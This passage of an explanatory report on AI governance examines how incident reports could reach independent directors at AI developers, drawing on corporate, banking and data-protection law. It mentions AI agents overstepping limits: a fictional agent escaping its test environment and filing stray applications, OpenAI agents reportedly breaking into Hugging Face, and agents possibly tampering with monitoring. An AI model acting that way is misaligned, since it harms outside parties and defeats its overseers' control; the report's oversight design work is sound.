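A board committee can be the wrong recipient if its members include executives. OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions. Its members were four directors: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. A fifth director, the retired general Paul Nakasone, joined in June. If an employee had sent the committee a warning that summer, it would have gone to Altman as well.

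That arrangement lasted less than four months. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, reported in September that Altman had left. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on.

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised as a company, OpenAI Group, controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The committee belongs to the Foundation's board but also oversees safety and security practices at the company. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, writes that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

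The main addition in 2026 was Paul Christiano, whose appointment to the Foundation's board and the committee became public in September. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board.

Christiano also works as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation states that in that job he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusals don't limit his work on the committee, so he could receive an incident report like any other member. His government colleagues might badly want to know what it said. His recusal stops him from acting on the report at the agency, but OpenAI would still need a clear rule about what he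 may pass on.

#### How independent is it?

The committee has a good claim to be independent of management. Altman no longer sits on it, and its chair is an academic. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He wrote this about the company in the week he joined its board, so he will probably not hesitate to open a report.

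The committee is less clearly independent of the company's financial success. The Foundation holds a large stake in OpenAI Group, so an incident that delays a profitable model also costs the Foundation money. Taylor chairs both boards. The committee also relies on management for much of its information, since OpenAI announced in 2024 that company leadership would brief it on safety evaluations of major models. Members who are willing to contradict an executive may therefore lack the information to do so.

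Staff have sometimes taken safety concerns to other bodies as well as the committee. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They then addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises management) and the Mission Advisory Council, because all three hold "oversight responsibility for safety". They denied misconduct and asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

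The letter gives one side of a dispute, and people protesting their dismissal have good reason to write to everyone. It still illustrates the intercom problem, because each of the three bodies could reasonably expect another to reply. An automatic report at OpenAI would be better addressed to Kolter by name, with another committee member as the alternate.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

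Anthropic placed a group of overseers outside its board. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic, 2023) describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the directors, and eventually a majority. The directors still oversee the company, and the trust holds them to the company's public purpose by choosing who they are.

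The board has seven seats. In October 2026, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who filled them:

- Ordinary shareholders had elected two directors, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president.
- Investors with preferred shares had elected one, Yasmin Razavi.
- The trust had elected three, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan.
- The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

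The empty seat matters because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. The trust's directors can outvote the others when all four of their seats are filled, but can only tie when three are. So for at least four months, the trust had the right to choose a majority of the board but had not fully used it.

#### What the trustees are entitled to know

A trust that can remove directors is only useful in an emergency if it hears about it. Anthropic explains that Class T shares entitle the trust to notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, and infers that the notice lets the trust object through the directors it elected.

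GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's frontier safety framework requires both the board and the trust to approve a risk report if the company's case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger its model adds to what already exists. Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026) reports that in April the trust gained the right to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.

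These rights cover things that Anthropic plans to do, such as transferring shares, or has written up, such as risk reports. They would not ensure that a trustee heard by the next morning about an incident such as a model sending a false tip to the police. The trust's other terms might, but Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported on 22 October that Anthropic had not disclosed them. It also described the trust as able to block important decisions, which is a stronger power than the right to notice in Anthropic's own account.

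#### How independent is it?

Anthropic (2026) said when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee in July that trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. Existing trustees choose new ones. Because they hold no equity, trustees are more financially independent than a typical outside director, who often receives shares as pay, or OpenAI's committee, whose parent body owns part of OpenAI.

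The trustees have closer ties to management than that description suggests. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and the trust now picks new ones in consultation with the company, according to Anthropic (2026). Terms last only a year. One trustee, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, joined in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Stubbs filled one of two vacancies in October and that Cuéllar's seat was still open. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. But a trustee who might want to work for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, and requiring a waiting period before trustees can take a job there would remove that reason.

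A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the required majority as growing over time and calls the trust a "modest experiment". Anthropic began marketing its shares to public investors in November 2026. Under its share-sale document, a company owned by the seven founders would hold 50.1% of the general vote once the sale closes, though the trust would still elect most directors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" and concludes that founders and employees together can overrule it.

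That judgment seems about right for incident reports. The four trustees in late October were the head of a health charity, the head of a security think tank, an economist and an astrophysicist. They could tell whether directors were neglecting a danger, but they would need help to read a network log. Their main power, replacing directors, is also too slow for an emergency. A report at Anthropic should go first to a named independent director. The trust should receive a copy of the most serious reports at the same time, so that the directors know someone outside the board is watching how they respond.

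Like these two bodies, other developers will find that people who understand the most advanced models well enough to judge an incident have often worked for the companies that build them, or may want to. Christiano, for example, worked for OpenAI before he oversaw it, and he was one of Anthropic's first trustees. A board that insists on recipients with no such history will get independent people who need a lot explained. It is more practical to name one person of each kind, with the more independent of the two as the first recipient.

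### What a recipient list needs

Tarnbrook's list names two people, both fictional, like the company. Margit Oyen chairs the risk committee, and Daniel Pryce, another independent director, is her alternate. Oyen's entry gives both her name and her office, because a report addressed only to the "chair of the risk committee" could arrive while the post was vacant, and reports addressed only to "Margit Oyen" would keep going to her after she had left the board.

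In the tabletop exercise, the chair was on a flight. An alternate who hears only after somebody notices her absence loses hours, so both directors receive every report at the same time. That seems to invite the problem Darley and Latané found, where each leaves it to the other. Tarnbrook avoids this by giving them different duties. Oyen has to answer the report. Pryce has to check whether she has answered by a set time and, if she hasn't, take over sole responsibility for it.

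Based on the experiment's figures, at least one of two listeners would respond about 86% of the time if each left it partly to the other, and about 98% of the time (1 − 0.15²) if both felt as responsible as a lone listener. The experiment studied students who heard a seizure, so the percentages themselves won't carry over to directors. The gain disappears if both directors are on the same flight, so Tarnbrook asks Pryce to stay reachable whenever Oyen is travelling.

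The list also has to exclude anyone the report implicates, who may be the chair, as at Blue Bell. Tarnbrook's chief executive normally gets each report when Oyen does, but not if it questions his own conduct. A report that questions Oyen's conduct goes to Pryce and a third independent director. Similarly, California's SB 53 excludes officers and directors from updates about a whistleblower's accusations against them.

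Tarnbrook excludes people from receiving the report only if it questions their individual conduct. A broader exclusion could leave no one to receive it, because the directors approve Clerk's test plan and an executive could argue that they all share the blame for a failed test. The person sending the report decides whom to exclude, and nobody in management can overrule her.

A person has to write the acknowledgement. If the only requirement had been to "acknowledge" OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach, an automatic reply would have met it while the email sat unread. Oyen's reply must state that she has read the report and when the risk committee will meet. While Clerk is in testing, she has a day to send it, because the release is on hold anyway. Once customers are using Clerk, Tarnbrook gives her four hours, and Pryce takes over if she hasn't replied by then.

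A list of recipients can go out of date without anyone noticing. If Cuéllar had been the only outside recipient listed at Anthropic in August, a warning about management would have gone to a member of management by September. Tarnbrook's company secretary updates the list the day anyone on it resigns, changes jobs or takes paid work from the company. Every quarter she sends each person a test message, which they have to answer from the phone they would use in an emergency. If Pryce doesn't reply within four hours, the secretary finds out why, and the risk committee names a temporary alternate that day.

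## How can a report reach directors without passing through executives?

Margit Oyen and Daniel Pryce can only answer reports that reach them. Tarnbrook's executives set the tester's pay, run the email system and decide who can read the logs, and naming Oyen in a policy does not change that. Lawmakers have worked on this problem for decades, often after a scandal. The table shows four routes they have created.

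| Route | Where it applies | Subject | When executives hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the audit committee | Companies listed on US exchanges | Accounting and auditing | Depends on the committee's procedures |
| Lawyers' reports "up the ladder" | Lawyers who represent companies before the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Breaches of securities law or of fiduciary duty | Usually before the directors |
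| Bank chief risk officer | US bank groups with at least $50 billion in assets | Any risk to the bank | The officer reports to both |
| Data protection officer | Organisations that must appoint one under EU law | Personal data | Possibly first, and possibly alone |

A stray form from Clerk would usually fall outside these routes. It isn't an accounting matter or a breach of securities law, Tarnbrook isn't a bank, and a data protection officer would get involved only if the form contained personal data. But each route has a different way of making a report harder to stop, and Tarnbrook can copy the useful parts.

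### The audit committee's hotline

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, now part of the U.S. Code's *§ 78j–1*, requires each listed company's audit committee to set up a way to receive complaints about accounting and auditing. Employees must be able to make these complaints confidentially and anonymously. The requirement also covers complaints from outsiders, as Perkins Coie's *Whistleblower Provisions of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* explains. A free phone line is one way to take employees' reports.

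Section 301 is best known for its hotline, but the clauses around it do more to keep executives out. Every committee member must be an independent director who takes no consulting fees from the company. The committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay them what the committee considers appropriate, so a finance chief can't end an investigation by refusing to fund it. Exchanges cannot list the shares of a company that breaks these rules and fails to correct the violation. The Code's notes record no amendment to these clauses since 2002.

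The Act is much vaguer about how a complaint gets from the phone call to the committee. It requires "procedures" and lets the committee write them. Having the legal department answer the calls and forward the serious ones would seem to satisfy the wording, but management would again be deciding which complaints reach the committee. Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) points out that neither the Act nor the rules under it state what a committee must do with a complaint it receives. The requirement also covers only accounting and auditing complaints, though California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to have an anonymous channel for reporting AI risks.

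Tarnbrook copies the funding clause, so Oyen's committee has its own budget for outside help. Oyen can hire an engineer to read Clerk's logs without asking the finance chief.

### Outside auditors and the one-day deadline

An older part of the same section of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in 1995, covers reports that someone holds back. It applies when a company's outside auditor finds signs of an illegal act.

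1. The firm tells management and makes sure the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
2. The firm reports directly to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, nobody has taken proper action, and the failure is serious enough to affect the firm's audit report or make it resign.
3. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and send the firm a copy of the notice.
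4. If the copy doesn't arrive, the firm has to resign or send its own report to the SEC within one business day. A firm that resigns still has to send the report.

If executives ignore the auditor, the report goes to the directors, and if they ignore it too, it goes to the SEC. The audit firm is also hard to intimidate, because the audit committee hires and pays it and private parties can't sue it over the contents of its report to the SEC. If the firm wilfully fails to send that report, the SEC can fine it.

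The conditions for reaching the board are narrow, and the firm has to judge several of them, such as whether management's response was "timely and appropriate". A trigger for AI incidents could keep the automatic deadlines and remove most of these judgments. Tarnbrook already does this in a small way, since Pryce takes over whenever Oyen doesn't reply in time.

### Lawyers who have to go over their client's head

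Sarbanes-Oxley also required the SEC to write rules for lawyers. Under the SEC's *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys*, known as Part 205, a lawyer with credible evidence of a material violation must report it to the company's chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must look into it. Unless the lawyer reasonably believes that the response was appropriate and timely, she must take the evidence to the audit committee, another committee of outside directors, or the full board.

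Under Part 205, which the SEC issued in February 2003, a lawyer has a personal duty to report evidence, so her boss can't cancel it by telling her to drop the matter. Once a junior lawyer has reported evidence to a supervisor, the supervisor becomes responsible for reporting it further. The section on supervisors had not been amended as of February 2026.

The ladder is slow because executives get the evidence first, and uncertain because much depends on what is reasonable. According to GlobalCapital's *Derivatives, Issuers & Counsel*, the duty begins when it would be unreasonable for a prudent lawyer not to conclude that a violation is reasonably likely. Two honest lawyers could disagree for weeks about whether a case meets that standard. With the consent of the board or one of its committees, a company can also satisfy the rule by having another lawyer review the evidence and advise that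 the company has a "colorable defense" (an arguable one). At least some directors then know about the matter, but the original lawyer has no further duty to press it, even if she still thinks the company is wrong.

Part 205 probably wouldn't have helped at General Motors, where outside lawyers warned in-house lawyers about punitive damages and the warning went no higher. Those lawyers were defending crash lawsuits, and a weak ignition switch is not in itself a breach of securities law.

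The SEC also offers companies a better design, the "qualified legal compliance committee," which a board forms from one audit committee member and at least two other directors who don't work for the company. A supervising lawyer can take a junior colleague's report directly to this committee, which then informs the chief legal officer and the chief executive. The directors therefore hear before the executives, which reverses the usual order. The company has to set up the committee before the report arrives, so it can't create one to handle an awkward case.

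### The bank officer with two bosses

Large American banks must employ a chief risk officer, an executive who sets limits on risk and monitors whether the business keeps to them. Under the Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), part of Regulation YY, this officer "must report directly to both the risk committee and chief executive officer". The officer must therefore report to the committee even if the chief executive disagrees with the officer.

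Other requirements support the dual reporting line. The risk committee receives the chief risk officer's reports at least once a quarter and keeps full records of its meetings. Its chair can't have worked for the bank in the past three years or be a close relative of anyone who was an executive officer in that time. The bank must also pay the chief risk officer in a way consistent with an objective assessment of risk, which would rule out a bonus that depends mainly on trading profits. The section applies to bank groups with at least $100 billion in assets. The consolidated text in the Federal Reserve's *12 CFR Part 252* has the same wording and also covers groups with $50–100 billion.

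Regulation YY doesn't state who can dismiss the chief risk officer. This is a serious omission, because an officer whom the chief executive alone can dismiss may lose her job for using her right to report to the committee. Quarterly reports are also too slow for an incident like Tarnbrook's eleven applications. Officers must report emerging risks to the committee, but the rule sets no deadline in hours or days.

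Regulators can also loosen such requirements. The OCC (2025), which supervises national banks, has separate guidelines on how large banks should divide the work of managing risk. In December 2025 it proposed applying them only to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, up from $50 billion. That would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to eight, according to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026). The OCC also asked whether banks should have more freedom in assigning roles to business units, risk managers and internal audit, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Smaller banks could keep their current structure under the proposal, but some may prefer a simpler one, and a reporting route that exists only because a regulator requires it can disappear once the requirement is lifted.

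### Protection for the data protection officer

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives the person who reports stronger protection than Regulation YY does. Some organisations must appoint a data protection officer to monitor how they handle personal data. Article 38, *Position of the data protection officer*, forbids the organisation to give this officer instructions on how to do the job, or to dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The organisation must also give the officer the necessary resources and access to the data.

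Article 38 of the GDPR requires a data protection officer to report to the "highest management level", which in many companies could mean the chief executive. A company could therefore comply while its independent directors heard nothing. Taïeb writes in *Determining the reporting line of the DPO* that neither the law nor the data protection authorities had explained which reporting lines meet this requirement, so organisations were free to choose. Thomas Helbing notes in *Data Protection Officer (Articles 37-39 GDPR)* that the officer also has no enforcement power.

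Even the ban on dismissal only stops an employer from dismissing the officer for doing her job. The employer can still cite a reorganisation or poor performance, and the officer then has to argue about the real reason after losing her salary.

### Internal audit

Schuett describes internal audit, the unit that checks a company's controls, as the third line in the widely used Three Lines Model. The first line is the people who build and sell the product, and they own its risks. The second line is specialists, such as the risk and compliance teams, who help and challenge the first. Internal audit doesn't run any part of the business, so it has no work of its own to defend. A chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells the board how reliable that assessment is.

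The head of internal audit is still an employee, so this independence depends on who controls the job. The Institute of Internal Auditors, which sets the profession's standards, wants the board to authorise the appointment and removal of the head of audit. Federal law makes a listed company's audit committee responsible for the outside auditor's appointment, pay and oversight, and Tarnbrook goes a little further than the Institute by treating its head of audit the same way. Oyen's committee hires the head of audit, sets her salary and budget, and is the only body that can dismiss her. Her bonus doesn't depend on Clerk's sales or its release date. The chief executive can submit written comments on her work, which she sees.

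She also speaks with the committee at every quarterly meeting with no executive in the room, even when she has nothing to report. If she had to request a session, the chief executive would know from the request that something was wrong, and he would want to know what. Because the session is always scheduled, nobody outside the room can tell from it whether she has raised a problem. Between meetings she can call Oyen directly.

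Her access to records matters just as much, because an auditor who has to ask the head of engineering for logs sees only the logs he chooses to send. Tarnbrook gives her a read-only account on the systems that store them. The system records what she opens, which protects customers and protects her if somebody accuses her of leaking. If a manager refuses her a document, Oyen receives the refusal and the manager's reason that day.

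#### The case for it at AI developers

Schuett argues that companies building the most advanced AI models need an internal audit team. When he wrote, he found no public evidence that any of them had one. His best argument concerns the tests that developers run for dangerous capabilities. The people who build a model often test it too, and they have strong reasons to release it quickly, so they may unintentionally play down a worrying result. A developer may also skip a test, or run a laboratory test that poorly reflects how people will use the model. Internal auditors could question how the company chooses its tests and attend the meetings where staff interpret the results.

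Auditors could also check whether a developer follows its own frontier safety framework. The frameworks Schuett examined include commitments to pause if safeguards are inadequate. A pause would be extremely expensive, so everyone involved has an incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Schuett cites OpenAI's November 2023 crisis as a warning about what happens when directors don't trust their information. The board dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly because members felt he had withheld information, and some directors then had to resign. Schuett concedes that nobody can tell whether an internal audit team would have changed anything.

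He also acknowledges drawbacks. Auditors take up researchers' time and could delay a release by weeks or months. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. Executives also find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, so he wants outside checks as well. This last problem is probably the most serious for an escalation path, because an audit team influenced by executives reassures directors when it should warn them.

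#### What to audit, and who should do it

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) assume the argument is correct and work through the practical choices.

| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| What to audit | The model, the systems around it, or the company's decision-making | Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but costs most and goes out of date fastest |
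| Who does it | Employees, employees with outside specialists, or an outside firm | Outsiders look more independent, but more secrets leave the building |
| How often | Yearly, every three or six months, when needed, or continuously | Frequent audits stay current, but interrupt the people building and testing models |
| What they may see | Anything from policies and organisation charts to logs and code | Deeper access produces better findings and greater security risks |

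An escalation path is part of a company's decision-making, which Gomez and colleagues rate as the cheapest area to audit and the slowest to go out of date. A company that can't afford to audit its models could therefore still check whether reports reach its board. Models change much faster, with about 110 days between major releases according to the paper, so a yearly audit's findings would be about three releases old by the next audit.

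They favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, so that employees can handle the most sensitive material while the specialists supply skills and credibility. To limit leaks, the company can give auditors different levels of access, time-limited accounts, or a secure room that no files leave. US law forbids the firm that audits a listed company's accounts from also running its internal audit.

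These ratings of high, medium and low compare designs and don't measure how well any AI company's auditors perform. They are still a useful guide to where a small audit budget should go first.

### Outside evaluators with a desk in the building

Another way around management is to bring in independent evaluators. In an embedded assessment, they get roughly the same access as an employee and usually work in the developer's offices. METR conducted the first one at an advanced AI developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. Charnock and colleagues report that the chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting such evaluators, and that Anthropic's chief executive promised "ongoing access".

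The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear plant, and the OCC keeps staff permanently at the largest banks. An evaluator who stays at an AI developer for months hears things that an occasional visitor wouldn't, including concerns that employees have never raised with management. Charnock and colleagues list this among the risks of staff access, because developers lose control over what people disclose. It is mostly a benefit for an escalation path, although employees may learn to watch what they say around the evaluator.

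The developer's executives may be able to end an evaluator's contract or narrow her access, even though they can't dismiss her or cut her salary. At OpenAI, the evaluators couldn't query the model involved, and the company could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the engagement. Charnock and colleagues therefore want the terms settled beforehand, with payment that doesn't depend on the findings and protection from lawsuits for testing within the agreed scope. The board should also control the agreement. If ending it early requires a vote of the directors, management has to explain why it wants to remove an evaluator.

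The same paper proposes escalation in three tiers. Serious or unresolved concerns pass from a senior safety employee to the board or a similar body. In exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety, the evaluators send a largely unredacted report to a government body. The last tier would give the others more force, but it may make developers less willing to host evaluators while the arrangement is voluntary.

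METR's public account of its work at Anthropic describes no formal route for escalation, yet the company fixed one of the reported flaws, which had left some agents' activity unmonitored, in less than 24 hours. That is encouraging, but fixing a bug requires little sacrifice, and a company would find it harder to act on a finding that would delay a product by three months.

Charnock and colleagues don't specify what should move a concern from one tier to the next. If a concern moves up when it is "unresolved", there needs to be a deadline, because otherwise a developer could claim for a year that a fix is coming. An evaluator who has left also won't know whether anyone fixed the problem until her next visit. A company could set a period, say 14 days, after which an open finding goes to the directors automatically. Tiers suit findings that take judgment, such as a monitor that seems too easy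 to fool. When an event meets a written trigger, the evaluator should tell the executives and the directors at once, as Tarnbrook's tester does.

### An alert that no person has to send

Software can send the report instead of a person. At Tarnbrook, a program scans the network log. When it finds an entry that meets the trigger, it sends the same message to Oyen, Pryce, the head of engineering and the chief executive within a minute. Nobody drafts the message, so nobody can soften it, and the tester doesn't have to decide whether to wake her boss at night.

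Whoever administers the program can still switch it off, so it sends the company secretary a short message every morning to show that it is running. If the message doesn't arrive, she tells Oyen. Two people have to approve any change to the program, one of them from outside engineering. An agent could also interfere with the program, so it runs from an account that Clerk can't use.

Alerts also create a security problem. An attacker who reads a message describing how Clerk escaped its test environment learns where the weakness is, and a director's personal email account may be much easier to break into than Tarnbrook's servers. The message therefore contains only the type of event, the time and a case number. Directors read the log extract on a company-managed device, after a second login step. The message never includes a link, because a criminal who learns what the alerts look like could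 send Oyen a fake alert and ask her to sign in.

Somebody could also hide a real alert among thousands of others, or a faulty agent could bury one by accident. The program therefore combines repeated alerts from the same cause and shows how many there were. Only alerts from the simple login-and-form trigger go straight to directors, while those from the broader monitor still go through an analyst first.

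Confidentiality is a harder problem. The logs contain customers' tax details, which directors seldom need, so the extract masks them. Charnock and colleagues warn that sharing incident reports and board minutes can expose them to compelled disclosure, in which a court or an authority orders the company to hand them over. Tarnbrook's lawyers might suggest sending every alert to the legal department first, in the hope of keeping it privileged, but that would put an executive back between the program and the board. It is safer to copy the lawyers in and limit the alert to facts. "Clerk logged in to an unlisted site at 02:14" is less damaging in court and more useful to Oyen than "serious security failure".

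An automatic alert, however, goes to the same four recipients even if the head of engineering caused the incident on purpose. A tester who suspects that still needs a way to tell Oyen alone.

### Do people use the routes they have?

Employees seem reluctant to use hotlines. Lipman, in *Improving the Flow of Information to the Audit Committee*, calls the Sarbanes-Oxley hotlines largely ineffective and cites a 2011 survey of American employees in which only 6% would use one. His main complaint is that hotlines have mostly failed to get managers to bypass the chief executive or finance chief. Managers often know the most about a serious problem, and they may also have the most to lose.

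The 6% figure needs some care because survey answers may differ from what people do, and because many employees would rather tell their own boss. That works well when the boss is honest, and a hotline exists for when it fails. But the figure still shows why an optional channel is a poor way to deliver a specific warning. If five people at Tarnbrook saw the eleven applications and each had an independent 6% chance of calling a hotline, the chance that at least one called would be about 27% (1 − 0.94⁵). The real chance could well be lower, since each might expect one of the others to call.

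Fear of punishment is a good reason to stay silent. Wells Fargo, an American bank, had an ethics hotline during the years when its staff opened large numbers of accounts that customers hadn't requested. Several former employees later said that the bank had fired them after they called the hotline. In 2017 the US Labor Department ordered the bank to rehire a manager who had lost his job in 2010 after reporting suspected fraud to his superiors and to the hotline, and to pay him about $5.4 million. Legal protection that takes about seven years to produce an order is unlikely to reassure an employee who depends on their salary.

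A senior officer with direct board access may also never hear of a problem. JPMorgan Chase already had a board risk committee and a chief risk officer in 2012, when a trading strategy at its London investment office lost $6 billion. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, testified that the London office, which had its own chief risk officer, had misinformed senior management. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer* concludes from this case that these committees and officers don't reduce risk. One loss can't establish that, because nobody knows how many losses the same officers prevented, and Regulation YY only took effect later. But if Dimon's account is right, JPMorgan had the same weakness as GM, because the information stopped below the level that had direct access to the board.

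Tarnbrook therefore starts its route with the tester and the network log. It also tries to prevent retaliation, since a lawsuit years later would do little for the tester. For two years after anyone sends Oyen a report, no manager can dismiss that person, cut their pay or move them to another team without Oyen's written consent. A manager with a good reason can explain it to her. The head of audit checks the payroll every quarter for changes nobody mentioned, and also checks who received a bonus, because withholding one is the easiest punishment to pass off as an ordinary decision.

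## What do AI companies and AI rules provide for now?

Tarnbrook had to borrow its escalation route from banks, audit committees and data protection law because the AI industry has little of its own to copy. The nearest American equivalent is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. It commits each company to a board committee that receives reports on the safety of its most advanced models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, not a reference to machines cleverer than any human.

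### One page of commitments

The accord runs to two pages, and one of those is for signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of controls and audits that each company agreed to:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls must also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways".
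2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this, receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes what they identify.

The committee gives staff someone other than an executive to send a warning to. That matters at a company like Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chair of the board, so a report addressed to the chair would reach management first. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* also quotes promising wording that the committee is to "receive reports from the teams operating the controls", which, read literally, means directors hear from the engineers themselves. But a company could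 probably also comply by having its head of safety combine the teams' reports into one quarterly paper, in which case an executive would again choose what the directors read.

The accord lacks most of the other parts of an escalation path. It doesn't specify which events require a report or set a deadline for reporting them. The closest it comes to a deadline is calling for processes to resolve issues "promptly", but a company can fix a problem without telling any director. It contains no penalty. It also doesn't define "independent", so a company could appoint a director who works for one of its largest investors.

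Suppose Tarnbrook had adopted the accord word for word instead of its own trigger. Clerk files the eleven stray applications, and the engineers repair the network setting. The internal team confirms the repair works, and the outside auditor lists the episode for the next assessment. The risk committee reads about it in its quarterly papers, a month after customers started using Clerk. Tarnbrook would have kept every promise in the accord, but its directors would have learned of the incident no sooner than they did without it.

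### The first deadlines

The accord had no dates for nine weeks, until the White House published some on 3 December. The companies had by then met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company has now agreed to do.

| Due by | What each company will do |
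|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that monitors the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent committee of directors to check compliance |

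The board meeting is the only item the companies merely "aim" to complete. It has the same deadline as the standards the committee is supposed to review, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. A committee that meets in late January may therefore have standards a few days old, no audit findings, and only management's account of how things are going. The meeting is still worth holding because the company must first decide who sits on the committee, and a trigger can't send anyone a report until that is decided.

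The December wording also blurs the useful distinction between monitoring and checking whether the monitoring works. The accord's internal team does the checking, whereas the team in the December list does the monitoring. If the same people do both, they will be assessing their own work, which is the problem Schuett wanted internal auditors to solve.

### How much is a moral obligation worth?

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way of enforcing it, and quotes Zuckerberg calling it "a start". The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. But Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

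The accord may carry some legal weight indirectly, although Pascal is right that no official can fine a company for skipping the January meeting. A director whose company signed the accord would find it awkward to tell a Delaware court that AI safety was never central to the business, or that nobody had thought of assigning it to a committee. No court has yet considered the point, and the General Motors case suggests that a committee with a respectable charter could protect directors from liability as easily as expose them to it.

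Having a committee also doesn't guarantee that warnings reach it. According to Duball, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that the company had ignored them. The newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing. OpenAI's board already had a safety committee with an outside chair, which is largely the structure the accord now sets out for everyone. Duball does not report whether the staff's concerns reached that committee. If they didn't, OpenAI lacked a rule to send them there, and the accord doesn't supply one; otherwise, the problem was how the directors judged them.

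### California's anonymous channel

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires information to reach directors. Large developers, defined as those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year together with their affiliates, must give certain employees a way to report concerns anonymously. The developer must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it need not share them with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

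These rules have several strengths. The duty to share covers every report made through the channel, including those that management considers trivial. The monthly updates make a complaint harder to ignore, since the person who made it will notice if the updates stop. The exclusion deals with the situation at Blue Bell, where the chairman was the person with the most to explain.

However, the channel is only for employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the law doesn't give this right to a salesperson who hears about a break-in from a customer. The employee must believe in good faith that the company has broken SB 53's rules for developers, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An agent that files a few false forms falls far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

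The channel is also slow. If a researcher reports a concern the day after the quarterly update goes out, the directors may not read it for three months. Executives can read it sooner, because the law doesn't specify who runs the channel. The company doesn't have to send the quarterly update to an accused executive, but the person who opens the complaint may work for that executive.

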